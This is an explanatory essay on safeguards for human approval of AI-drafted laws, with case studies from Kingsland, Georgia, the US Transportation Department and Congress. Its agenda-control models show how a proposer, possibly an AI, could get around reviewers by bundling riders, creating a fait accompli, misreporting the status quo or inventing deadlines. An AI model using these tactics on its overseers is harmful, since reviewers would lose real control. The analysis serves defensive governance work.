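# Safeguards for human ratification of AI-drafted policy

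## What human ratification of AI-drafted policy is and how it works today

Human ratification of AI-drafted policy means that an AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, writes a law, regulation or other public rule, and an official, legislature or electorate decides whether it takes effect. City councils, federal agencies and members of the US Congress already work this way to some degree, though few of them announce it. People formally stay in charge because nothing becomes law without their approval, but their actual control depends on what they can reject and when.

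The proposer is the AI system that drafts a policy, along with anyone who directs it. The reviewers are the officials, legislators or voters who can approve or refuse the proposal. Ratification is their decision, and the draft does not take effect without it. The reversion point is what holds if they refuse. This is often existing law, but not always. For example, if a town's budget expires on June 30 and the council rejects the new one on June 29, the reversion point may be no spending, so a member who dislikes the new budget may well vote for it anyway.

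A proposer often also has agenda control, the power to decide which proposals reach a vote, in what form and in what order. A proposer with this power can get people to approve terms they don't want, even when they are free to refuse them.

One way is bundling, which joins several measures so that reviewers can only accept or refuse them together. Suppose an AI system drafts a transit plan for a city. The plan brings back the night buses, which nearly everyone wants, but section 14 lets the transit agency give passengers' location records to the police, which most people don't want. Because there is only one vote, the plan passes on the popularity of the night buses, and the police get the records. An extra measure unrelated to the rest of the proposal, such as a liability waiver for a software supplier inside a flood-relief bill, is called a rider.

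A fait accompli is a change made before approval that makes refusal difficult or pointless. For example, a school district might start assigning pupils by an AI-drafted formula in August but schedule the board's vote on the formula for November. By then, families would have bought uniforms and some would have moved house. The board could still reject the formula, but it would have to move four thousand children in the middle of the school year.

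Incremental steps divide a large change into parts that each look too small to refuse. Suppose a benefits office lets its software settle claims of up to $1,000 without a caseworker. Every quarter the AI system proposes raising the limit by 5 percent, and the director signs because the first rise is only $50 and each later one looks little worse than the last. After ten years the limit is about $7,040, though nobody was ever asked to approve or refuse a sevenfold increase.

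Five proposed safeguards are meant to counter these maneuvers. An itemized vote gives reviewers a separate decision on each part of a proposal, so the city could have its buses and keep its location records. Under a reversibility requirement, people must be able to undo a policy after it takes effect without unacceptable expense or disruption. A sunset clause ends a policy on a set date unless reviewers approve it again. Cumulative-effect review compares the combined effect of many approved steps with a fixed earlier baseline, which in the benefits office would be the original $1,000. A cooling-off period adds a wait, either before the vote or between approval and the policy taking effect. Any of the five can include an emergency exemption, which lets officials skip the safeguard when someone declares the matter urgent.

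### Present practice

In an early case in 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a city councilman in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023) reported that he put the text before the council without changing a word or saying where it came from, and the council passed it.

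A much fuller record exists for Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. In the fall of 2026, the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 public records requests to over 120 local governments, asking for the chatbot sessions behind their laws. Some refused, and a handful sent screenshots. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, sent all 1,974 ChatGPT sessions from November 2023 to September 2026, all on a free account. Hsieh's article in Transformer, *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), follows one ordinance from prompt to vote. On December 23, 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT some data center regulations proposed in DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, and told it to rewrite them for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. It wrote and edited most of the document, including the preamble, the water and noise standards, and the rules for testing generators. The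 council passed the ordinance 3-0, with one member absent.

Nobody told the council members before their votes that a chatbot had written the texts, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), a summary of Hsieh's findings. Before the vote on the ordinance, which Spell had submitted, one member praised the work but admitted not knowing who had put it together. Kingsland has no written policy on the use of AI.

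It is harder to determine how long the review took. The council adopted the ordinance on March 9, 2026 (News4JAX, *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules*, 2026), 76 days after the first draft, but that interval doesn't show how much time anyone spent reading it. Other texts moved faster. An anti-discrimination policy was generated from a single prompt and passed four days later with only the contact details changed, and some sessions lasted as little as three minutes before their output went onto the council's agenda. Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance gets human review. Spell also said that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written when it needs no editing. Both statements can be true, but they leave it largely unclear what "review" involves.

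The problems the review missed are better evidence of how careful it was than the time it took. The ordinance confined data centers of more than 100,000 square feet to light and heavy industrial zones. Hampton (2026) points out in *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* that Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district, which anyone comparing the draft with the zoning code could have seen. The council also voted without the public hearing that Georgia law requires before zoning decisions, although Spell maintains that this ordinance may not have needed one. The text also gave the city manager, who had submitted it, power to waive the requirement for closed-loop cooling, which reuses water instead of drawing a constant fresh supply. A reviewer would want to be told about that clause, whether it came from Spell or the chatbot.

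Eleven days after the vote, a businessman requested new zoning for almost 700 acres, so that an industrial park that could include data centers could go there. In April, a local river conservation group alerted Spell that the council had skipped the hearing. The commander of the nearby submarine base urged the city to hold off on the rezoning, and the businessman withdrew the request. The city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days, and Spell apologized for an "unintentional procedural oversight." The Current's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026) reported that Spell was now recommending a moratorium. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reported that the council later rescinded the ordinance. Ratification failed in Kingsland, but repeal worked, and it was easy because the rezoning had not gone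 through. If a developer had broken ground that spring, the council would have faced an outcome that nobody had planned and that repeal could not easily undo.

Two commissioners in Fulton County, Georgia, argued over AI tools in September 2026 after a commissioner said that AI had drafted some agenda items in whole or in part, according to WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026).

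Spell was one busy official saving time, but the US Department of Transportation set out to do the same at scale. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the department planned to write federal transportation rules with its own version of Google's Gemini. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a meeting that getting a draft rule out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. Zerzan wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for the White House office that reviews federal regulations, in 30 days. Complex rules ordinarily take months and sometimes years. According to notes of the meeting, Zerzan did not want perfect rules or even very good ones, only "good enough," and spoke of "flooding the zone." By then the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

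More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration the month before. The presenter told them that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations and that staff could do the rest. The sample it produced looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public filing in which an agency lays out a new rule, but one staffer remembered it lacking the text of the rule itself. Several employees were alarmed. They said that rulemaking takes expertise in the subject and in existing statutes, regulations and case law, and that a mistake could lead to a lawsuit, injuries or deaths. One of them called the plan "wildly irresponsible." Another understood that the job would now be to proofread Gemini's output. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, likened the plan to having a high school intern do the rulemaking. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000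 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since President Trump's return to office.

The 20 minutes and the 30 days are targets that an official announced, not measurements of finished rules, and one administration technology official dismissed the department's talk of leading the government on AI as marketing. The complaint about errors may fade as models improve, but the complaint about proofreading gets stronger with time, because a person who only proofreads gradually loses the knowledge that made the proofreading useful. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported a related worry in July that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend, which matters when someone challenges a rule in court.

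The nonpartisan lawyers in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, who turn members' ideas into bill text, already have a heavy workload. They have no vote, so they are not reviewers in the sense used here, but they provide quality control before an idea becomes a statute. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) gives the office's caseload from its own testimony. In the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024, the office prepared 21,484 amendments and 30,494 bills, nearly three times the number of bills that members went on to introduce. It had 78 attorneys in the first session of the next Congress. The figures cover different periods, but they suggest a rough load of 390 bills per attorney over two years, or nearly four a week, not counting amendments. Because the office has been hiring, its attorneys' average experience has fallen 22 percent since the 116th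 Congress, and 58 percent of them have served for less than ten years. Requests in 2025 were 72 percent higher than two years earlier, according to Gizmodo's *It's absolutely terrifying AI is reportedly slopping up the bills in Congress*, though it is unclear how much of that rise comes from AI.

The most quoted claim about the office is that its lawyers take longer to fix an AI-drafted bill than to write one from scratch. It comes from a single unnamed person who has advised the office on the technology and spoke to Politico, not from the office itself. The claim is plausible, though, and Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, has given a good example of why. Somebody has to decide whether money should be provided through a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A chatbot can draft any of these equally smoothly, so the lawyer has to find out whether the member meant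 the one in the draft.

TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026), which quotes Ballou, places this in a longer decline. In the postwar decades, the chief tax drafter, Ward Hussey, questioned committee staff about their policy choices and the alternatives before writing any statutory language. Since the 1990s, text has often come first, with the policy worked out alongside it. A chatbot that goes straight from an idea to a bill skips the questioning, so reviewers may approve choices that no person made. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that one House member's language for the annual defense bill entered the public record with Claude's advice to the drafter still in it. TaxProf Blog allows that drafters could instead go back and forth with the AI and recover some of Hussey's process.

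### When people keep only the veto

In each of these cases, a person set the direction and had an AI system draft the text. Spell wanted data center rules before a data center arrived, and Zerzan wanted more regulations, faster. The feared case is one in which AI systems decide what to propose, draft it and arrange the order of votes, and people keep only the right to refuse.

The first case can become the second without anyone deciding on the change. Spell was also working on an ordinance about water backflow, which is water running from a customer's pipes back into the public supply. ChatGPT offered to turn the draft into a full ordinance, then to add a fee resolution, then to write a guide for staff. Spell answered "yes" each time, Hampton reports, and two weeks later the city approved the package almost unchanged. It included a $25 annual registration fee that, according to the city's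 water superintendent, should have been a one-time charge. Spell began the conversation and could have ended it at any point, but ChatGPT suggested the fee resolution and Spell simply didn't veto it. Justin Ubert, a technology official at the federal Transportation Department, expects this kind of role to become normal. Ubert told a conference in January 2026 that many people see humans as a "choke point," and predicted that humans would eventually fall back into overseeing AI systems as those systems deal with one another.

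*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed argument for why this matters even if the veto survives. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present partly because people deliberately influence them, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labor and thought to run. The second reason is easy to overlook because the need for people has always been there. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to keep its citizens represented than one that depends on their taxes.

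If AI takes over the work, the second hold disappears and the first weakens. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. The damage also spreads, because economic power gives influence over policy, which brings more economic power. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, possibly permanently. The argument doesn't assume that AI systems conspire or that their abilities jump suddenly. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that making every AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this outcome.

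On this view, a society that only ratifies policy keeps deliberate control, because its reviewers can still vote, but loses the influence they had when something depended on their work. The reviewers also no longer learn a subject by drafting policy on it.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice this and stop it. They answer that the pressures on one system spread to the others, since companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of the profit on shaping policy and public opinion. That explains how resistance could fail, but doesn't show that it will. Events in Kingsland provide a little evidence for each side. People there noticed the data center ordinance and got rid of it, but the 700 acres involved gave them a reason to look. The water fee gave nobody a comparable reason, and the superintendent's correction came out in conversation with a reporter.

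A more serious objection is that none of this is new. Ascher (2026) was not writing about gradual disempowerment in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, but the argument also applies to it. Senior officials have always given work to subordinates who make mistakes, and have managed the risk with clear instructions and careful checking. AI systems can be treated as diligent junior staff. The old problems of delegation "may not be solved, but at least they are familiar," Ascher writes. If that is right, a government that drafts with AI needs good management more than a theory of human disempowerment.

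Ascher, however, attaches strict conditions. An agency should generate only as much as people can properly check, and it should not use AI output at all where checking it would take as much effort as doing the analysis. If Politico's source is right about the House, many AI-drafted bills already fail that second condition. Ascher also expects trouble from rubber-stamping and from automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine because its output looks authoritative, and recommends extreme skepticism toward plans like the Transportation Department's.

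The comparison with junior staff therefore assumes that the manager can tell good work from bad, and can slow the work down to the speed of checking without falling behind. A city manager can judge an intern's memo, but it is much less clear that a council can judge a 400-page code from a system that knows more law, engineering and economics than all the council's members combined. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to companies that don't, and cities, agencies and countries may face the same pressure from their rivals. Each of the five safeguards has to protect reviewers even when the proposer is more capable than they are, and has to stay in use even when competitors gain by skipping it.

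## How a proposer can get its way despite a veto

Economists and political scientists worked out how much a veto protects its holder decades before AI systems drafted laws. They were thinking of school superintendents, highway departments and committee chairs, but the same arithmetic applies to any proposer that decides which question the reviewers answer. A veto protects one well-informed person fairly well, but a group much less.

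### One reviewer, one offer

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied a proposer who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Voters either accept an official's budget or get the amount the law prescribes when a budget fails. In this setup, which Romer and Rosenthal treated as a monopoly, nobody else can put a rival budget on the ballot, so voters who want an amount in between can't hold out for it.

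To see how the monopoly works, suppose a city is choosing the size of its emergency dispatch system, on a scale where today's system is 0. The reviewer wants to expand it to 4, and the proposer wants to expand it to 10. The reviewer judges every policy by its distance from 4. Today's system and a system of size 8 are equally far from 4, so the reviewer will accept anything from 0 to 8, and the proposer offers 8. At exactly 8 the reviewer is indifferent between the offer and today's system. Romer and Rosenthal assume a yes in such cases, but a cautious proposer could offer 7.9. The reviewer ends up as far from its ideal as before, and the proposer gets all the benefit of the change.

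The worse the reversion point, the more the proposer can ask for. If refusal leaves the city at some point *r* below 4, the reviewer will accept an offer as high as 8 − *r*. Romer and Rosenthal proved a version of this for majority votes on a budget. As long as the reversion point is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never shrinks the budget that passes. If it is already at or above that level, no budget larger than the reversion point can pass.

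Their illustration was a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge and must destroy it to build the new one. Under the department's monopoly, the worse the old bridge is, the bigger the new one that voters approve, and if the old one is bad enough, they approve a bridge that every one of them considers too big. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, if the city should build at all, the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on how good the old one was.

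Some evidence suggests that officials ask for as much as will pass. *Relaxing Electoral Constraints in Local Education Funding* examines a California policy that lowered the share of votes needed to pass school construction bonds. Local governments responded with larger proposals, which received less support from voters, and approved spending doubled. This fits the model, though the policy changed the vote requirement without changing the reversion point.

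### Moving the reversion point

Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the law fixes the reversion point and the proposer can't change it. A fait accompli breaks that assumption. Suppose the city shuts down the old dispatch system before the vote, so that refusal now means −3, a worse service than today's. That is 7 away from the reviewer's ideal, so the reviewer will accept anything up to 11, and the proposer can ask for its own ideal, 10. The reviewer agrees because 10 is only 6 away, although the service was 4 away before the proposer acted. Nobody deceived or coerced the reviewer at the vote, and by then accepting was the right choice.

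| Reversion point | Reviewer accepts | Proposer offers | Reviewer's final distance from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | only 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 8 | 4 |
| −2 | −2 to 10 | 10 | 6 |
| −3 | −3 to 11 | 10 | 6 |

As the table shows, the proposer could have done less damage, since a fall to −2 would have been enough. An old system that breaks down from neglect gives the proposer the same advantage, so the damage needn't be deliberate.

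Bundling takes the reviewer's gains in another way. Let one item be worth +5 to the reviewer and another −4, with refusal worth 0. Together they come to +1, so the bundle passes. If the reviewer could vote on each item, the first would pass, the second would fail, and the result would be +5. The bundle therefore costs the reviewer 4, and the proposer could have added unwanted terms worth nearly 1 more before losing the vote. (The sum wouldn't work for non-separable preferences, where the worth of one item depends on what happens to the other.)

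In all of these cases the reviewer does at least as well as the reversion point at the time of the vote. A single, fully informed reviewer with a veto is guaranteed this result, because they can always refuse and they know what refusal would bring. The guarantee also holds over any number of votes, because if each accepted policy is at least as good as the one it replaces, the last is at least as good as the first. Incremental steps can bypass the guarantee only when the reviewer misses some of each step's disadvantages. A fait accompli bypasses it by making the reversion point worse without a vote.

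A misinformed reviewer has no such guarantee, because people vote on what they believe. The reviewer may be wrong about the proposal. If the item that looks like −4 is really −7, the bundle looks like +1 but is worth −2. The reviewer may also be wrong about the reversion point. Suppose the old dispatch system works well, but the proposer's report persuades the reviewer that it will fail within the year and that refusal means −3. The reviewer then accepts 10, which is 6 from the ideal, so the false report has the same result as shutting the system down. Such errors seem more likely as the gap in knowledge grows, and a council that relies on the proposer for its facts may have no way to find them.

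### When the reviewers are a group

Councils, legislatures and electorates decide by majority. When policies differ on a single issue and each member prefers those closer to their own position, the majority votes with its median member, so the figures above still hold. With several issues, a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though each member ranks the policies consistently. The guarantee for a single reviewer over many votes then no longer holds, because it depended on the last policy being at least as good as the first.

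McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that a proposer can use such cycles to get any outcome it likes by putting the right proposals to a vote in the right order. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey proved that under fairly weak assumptions a chain of majority votes connects almost any two policies. The chain can end at a policy that everyone likes less than some available alternative. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), which grew partly out of a real committee decision, reported that controlling the agenda is sometimes enough to determine what a group decides, though the range of such cases was not yet known.

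McKelvey's proposer faces short-sighted voters, who compare only the two policies in front of them. Voters who think ahead might refuse the first step, and work by Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast in the 1980s gave this idea some support, at least where the proposer has to announce the whole series of proposals in advance. But *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) showed that foresight often stops helping voters once the proposer can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote.

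Their example has four policies, w, x, y and z, and it works with as few as three voters.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The policy in force is z, which the proposer likes least. In each of three rounds, the proposer puts a policy to a vote against the current one, and the winner goes into the next round. The winner of the third round takes effect.

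Voters 2 and 3 prefer y to z, voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x. So if the voters are short-sighted, the proposer can offer y, then x, then w, and win each vote. Yet all three voters prefer the starting policy, z, to the final policy, w.

Voters who foresee this sequence still approve the same three proposals. Working backward from the last round shows why. In that round, the proposer will offer the best policy it can get past a majority, so it can replace x with w, y with x, or z with y. If y is in force in the second round, approving x leads to w in the last round, while refusing x keeps y, which the proposer then replaces with x. Voters are therefore choosing between w and x, and voters 1 and 3 choose w by approving x. If z were still in force in the second round, the proposer would offer y. Approval would lead to x and refusal to y, so voters 1 and 2 would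 approve, and the final result would be x.

In the first round, approving y leads eventually to w, and refusing it leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so y passes. Voter 1 votes for y over z, even though y is their last choice and z their first, because z would not survive either way.

Voters 1 and 3 might promise each other to refuse every offer. But if they held out until the last round, the proposer would offer y, voter 3's favorite, and voter 3 would join voter 2 in passing it, leaving voter 1 with the worst policy on the list. A promise that voter 3 couldn't break would protect them both. How far blocs of voters could weaken the proposer in general is probably the most useful question Ali and colleagues leave open.

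### How far the result reaches

The proposer succeeds in the example because, for every policy except its favorite, there is another that both it and a majority strictly prefer. Ali and colleagues call this condition manipulability. They prove that, with a finite list of policies and no ties in anyone's preferences, if the condition holds and there are enough rounds, the proposer is certain to get its favorite from any starting point. One round fewer than the number of policies is always enough. If the condition fails, there is at least one starting point from which the proposer can't get its favorite. For instance, if a majority preferred x to w in the example, the proposer could move the voters from z to x, but never to w, however many rounds it had.

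Extra issues make the condition easier for the proposer to meet. On a single issue, the proposer gets stuck anywhere between the median voter's ideal and its own, since any step toward its ideal loses the majority. With two issues, it can still get stuck, and there is always some position where it does if its ideal lies outside the area spanned by the voters' ideals. With three or more, it almost never gets stuck, at least when people judge policies by their distance from their ideals. From nearly any position, the proposer can make a small concession that wins over a majority and barely hurts itself, then take a small step toward its ideal that more than makes up for the loss. The majority is still better off than before, so the change passes. Near agreement among voters doesn't protect them if the proposer has enough rounds.

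A proposer facing a vote on one or two issues gains by adding a third, even if the existing policy on the third is already exactly what it wants, because the extra issue gives it something to trade with. This advantage is different from hiding an unwanted item behind a popular one.

A proposer has even more power when its proposals can move money or other benefits between voters, because it can take from those whose support it doesn't need and offer a little to the rest. Ali and colleagues calculate that, with *n* voters and *q* votes needed to pass, *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up, are enough for the proposer to get everything it wants. On a council of nine, three rounds are enough if the rule requires five or six votes, five rounds if it requires seven, and nine rounds if it requires eight. Supermajorities can therefore slow the proposer down, but the formula gives a number of rounds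 for every rule except unanimity, where it would divide by zero.

A deadline can help the proposer by assuring voters that its last offer is final. If it offers x in the last round, the voters know they will get x, because no time is left to change it. Without a deadline, the proposer can keep making proposals until it chooses to stop or loses a vote. If the voters adopt x, it will then propose w and win, so passing x means getting w. Voters 2 and 3 prefer y to w, so once y is in force they reject both x and w. Starting from z, the proposer therefore gets only y. With a deadline, it would get y in one round, x in two and w in three.

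The proposer generally does best with several rounds and a fixed deadline, and never does better with unlimited reconsideration than with a single offer. Ali and colleagues conclude that a proposer may gain by inventing a deadline. The proposer could create a crisis, or attach its proposal to something that already has a date, such as raising the limit on government debt. When money is at stake, three rounds' notice of the deadline is usually enough under majority rule. An AI system that can redraft in minutes could fit more rounds into the time available, if the reviewers agree to vote that often.

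These results assume that only the proposer can make proposals and that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. Real voters fall somewhere between McKelvey's voters, who don't look ahead at all, and those in Ali and colleagues' model, who look ahead perfectly. The proposer wins against both, but that doesn't prove it would win against a mixture, and Ali and colleagues leave the question open. There is also little direct evidence that any real proposer has this much power. Ali and colleagues cite findings that the chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy, but that is much weaker than full control.

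A group is immune to agenda control if one policy always beats every other in a straight majority vote, because the order of votes then makes no difference. *No Way Out* (Anesi and Yu, 2025) models a committee that learns about policies by trying them. If the committee has this immunity and a special-interest group forces its policy through once, the committee will choose that policy at least as often over time as it would have without the interference. If the committee lacks the immunity, the early push can backfire, because it changes what the committee learns. A united council may therefore be less vulnerable to manipulation of the order of votes but more vulnerable to someone putting a policy in place without its approval.

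The most dependable protection in these models is a veto held by one person. If that person's favorite policy differs from the proposer's, the proposer can never move the group away from it, so the manipulability condition fails and the theorem no longer applies. In the example, whichever voter held the veto would get their first choice. Voter 1 would keep z in force, voter 2 would stop the series at x, and voter 3 would stop it at y. A veto holder won't always get their first choice, but an informed one never ends up worse off than at the start unless the reversion point moves. "Humans keep a veto" can therefore mean that one person can refuse a proposal or that it takes a majority, and the two protect people very differently. If it takes a majority, people can use the veto freely and competently and still end up with a policy that all of them like less than the one they gave up. Giving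 everyone a veto would prevent that, but one person could then block any improvement.

### What each safeguard changes

An itemized vote splits the bundle and gives the reviewer +5 instead of +1. It can also keep a proposer from turning one issue into three, if the proposer can't link them again in a later round. It does nothing about the offer of 8, which was already a single item, and it would not have stopped w, because the voters considered y, x and w one at a time.

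Before the vote, reversibility protects the reversion point. If the city has to keep the old dispatch system working until then, refusal still means 0 and the proposer can't get more than 8. After the vote, being able to undo a policy keeps reconsideration open-ended, which held the proposer to y. However, someone has to be able to propose going back, and in both models only the proposer can make proposals.

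The value of a sunset clause depends on what happens when the policy ends. Suppose the city has adopted the dispatch system of size 8 and it comes up for renewal. If expiry would bring back the old system at 0, the proposer can offer 8 again and the reviewer gains nothing. If the old system is gone and expiry would leave the city at −3, the proposer can ask for 10. Romer and Rosenthal similarly warned in 1978 that proposed legislation requiring Congress to reauthorize federal programs at least every five years might strengthen the agencies whose programs Congress was unwilling to lose. The expiry date is also a deadline that everyone knows in advance.

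Cumulative-effect review would make a large difference in the three-voter example if it ended in a binding vote between the final policy and z. The voters would reject w by three votes to none and x by two to one, so the proposer could get only y. This works only if the baseline stays at z and no further round follows the vote. The review is weaker against a fait accompli. The reviewer would see that a system of size 10 is farther from what they wanted than the original system, but would accept it anyway if refusal still means −3.

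A cooling-off period reduces the number of rounds that fit before a deadline. If there is time for only one, the proposer gets y instead of w. The wait also gives reviewers time to discover that the −4 is really a −7, or that the old system works after all. The wait doesn't help once the system is off, because the city then spends it at −3. An emergency exemption could cancel even the benefit of fewer rounds, since an official who declares an emergency can create the deadline and remove the wait at the same time.

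## Voting on each item separately

An itemized vote is the most direct way to counter bundling, and it can work very well against a rider that someone has noticed. But someone has to decide where one item ends and the next begins. If the proposer decides, separate votes can produce results that the same reviewers would have rejected as a package.

### How to divide a proposal

A proposer could divide its own draft, but the one behind the transit plan would have a strong incentive to present the night buses and the location records as a single item. A court or a legislature's lawyers could divide the draft instead, which would give them some power over what passes. The simplest arrangement lets any reviewer demand a separate vote on any part, and it takes very little drafting. In 2025, US senators Blackburn and Cantwell proposed an amendment to remove one section of a huge budget bill, and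 its whole operative text was "Strike section 40012."

A part of a proposal can reasonably count as one item if it could take effect alone and its merit doesn't depend on what happens to another part. Sometimes only one of two parts depends on the other. Kingsland's data center ordinance required closed-loop cooling and let the city manager waive the requirement. The waiver would have no effect without the requirement, which works on its own, so the council could have voted on the requirement first and the waiver second.

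It is harder to tell whether two items can be judged separately on their merits. Night buses and a fare increase to pay for them could each take effect alone, but a council member who wants both might oppose the buses without the money. That member's preferences are non-separable, so it makes sense to keep the two measures together. But a proposer can create such a connection on purpose. If the transit plan has the police guard the night buses using passengers' location records, section 14 becomes part of running the buses. An AI system could rewrite a whole plan this way in minutes. Reviewers can ask for a version without the connection, and if the buses still run in that version, the connection was unnecessary.

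The rules must also set in advance what happens to the rest of a proposal when one part is rejected. If the whole proposal fails, voting on each item offers no protection, because rejecting section 14 would again mean losing the buses. If the rest always passes, the council might approve the buses but reject the fare increase. A sensible default is that the rest passes unless the reviewers themselves have agreed beforehand that two parts depend on each other.

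### The moratorium on state AI laws

The US House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which ran to 1,037 pages, by a single vote on May 22, 2025. According to PolitiFact, a 450-word section would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that limit AI. The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025) reported that the final version reached the floor at 10:40 p.m. the evening before the vote, which left members about eight hours to read it.

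On June 3, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia wrote that she had not known about the AI section and would have voted no if she had. MeriTalk reported that she had thought the vote was about taxes, energy and border security. The bill passed by one vote, so her no would have defeated it, at least until its leaders changed it or won over another member. Representative Mike Flood of Nebraska made a similar admission about a clause that limited judges' power to hold people in contempt for violating court orders.

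Neither clause was secret. Democrats had objected to the AI section during the debate, and the contempt clause had come out of committee three weeks before the vote. As The New York Times pointed out, members of Congress often find it convenient to blame the size of a bill for the parts their voters dislike. Greene may well have been telling the truth, but the episode is better evidence that members don't read such bills than that anyone hid the clause.

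The Senate's Byrd Rule bars measures that are mainly unrelated to the budget from this kind of bill. Senators led by Ted Cruz got past this rule by rewriting the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, found that this version complied. A proposer that drafts quickly could presumably rewrite measures to get past most tests of whether they belong in a bill.

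One opponent, Senator Marsha Blackburn, then agreed with Cruz to cut the ten years to five and exempt certain state laws. The deal collapsed, and Blackburn joined Senator Maria Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole section. After 4 a.m. on July 1, the Senate struck it by 99 votes to 1. It then passed the rest of the bill 51-50, and Trump signed it on July 4. Voting on the moratorium separately let the Senate reject it and keep the rest of the bill.

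The 99 votes overstate the opposition. Cruz, the moratorium's sponsor in the Senate, also voted to remove it, and the only vote against removing it came from Thom Tillis, who opposed the broader bill. In *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Brown and O'Brien (2025) report that Jim Steyer, who heads the advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the moratorium, said it had looked as if it might survive hours earlier. Cruz said that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. He had an interest in thinking so, but Andrews also described momentum behind the compromise in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. The Markup (2025) credited the result to a handful of Republicans who, together with the Democrats, could outvote a slim majority. Once the moratorium was sure to lose,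 its remaining supporters had little reason to go on record for something that 17 Republican governors opposed. Nobody knows how many senators would have voted for it if the count had been close.

The refusal didn't settle the matter either. Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reports that within five months, Republican lawmakers were again seeking support for language to block state AI laws. An executive order followed in December 2025, a White House framework in March 2026 and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement in July. None of these is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The main bill now before Congress is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It would bar new state obligations on AI developers in three areas, and its Democratic co-sponsor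 wants stricter state laws to survive. The proposal may have narrowed because it had to win a vote on its own, though the coming change to a Democratic House probably contributed too.

Legislators still try to use riders. In September 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to attach one to another bill that Congress was likely to pass.

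### Rules that limit a bill to one subject

Most American states try to prevent such bundles in advance. Briffault, in *The Single-Subject Rule*, counts 43 state constitutions that limit each act of the legislature to one subject. According to Marshfield (2026), in *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative*, 24 states let citizens propose laws for a statewide vote, and 18 of them apply the rule to these initiatives. The Romans had already banned laws that joined unrelated provisions in 98 BC, because lawmakers had been passing unpopular measures by tying them to popular ones.

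Courts that enforce the rule often say they are preventing "logrolling," but they use the word for two different things, which *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (Gilbert 2006) separates. In true logrolling, or vote trading, measures that would each fail alone pass together because their supporters combine. Suppose a bridge is worth +5 to the east side of a city and −1 to each of the north and south sides, while a clinic is worth +5 to the north and −1 to each of the others. If each district has one vote and the projects are voted on separately, each loses 2-1. Together they are worth +4 to the east, +4 to the north and −2 to the south, so the pair passes and the city gains 6 overall.

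Vote trading can also do harm. If each project were worth only +3 to its own district and −2 to each of the others, the pair would still pass, and the city would lose 2 overall. Gilbert claims only that trading isn't necessarily harmful, and he considers riders distinct and more threatening. He also argues that putting a compromise into one act makes it easier for the public to see. If the east and north had to vote on the bridge and the clinic separately, their deal would depend on a promise that appears in neither text, and whichever district got its project first could break it.

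One way to tell a rider from a necessary part of a bargain is to remove the item and see whether the rest still passes. The budget bill passed the Senate without the moratorium, so the moratorium looks more like a rider. Courts usually don't know what voters think of each provision, so they ask whether the provisions belong together, and the answer depends on how broadly a judge describes them. A Montana court observed that an initiative to "improve Montana's government" could change nearly all of the state's constitution and still have a single subject.

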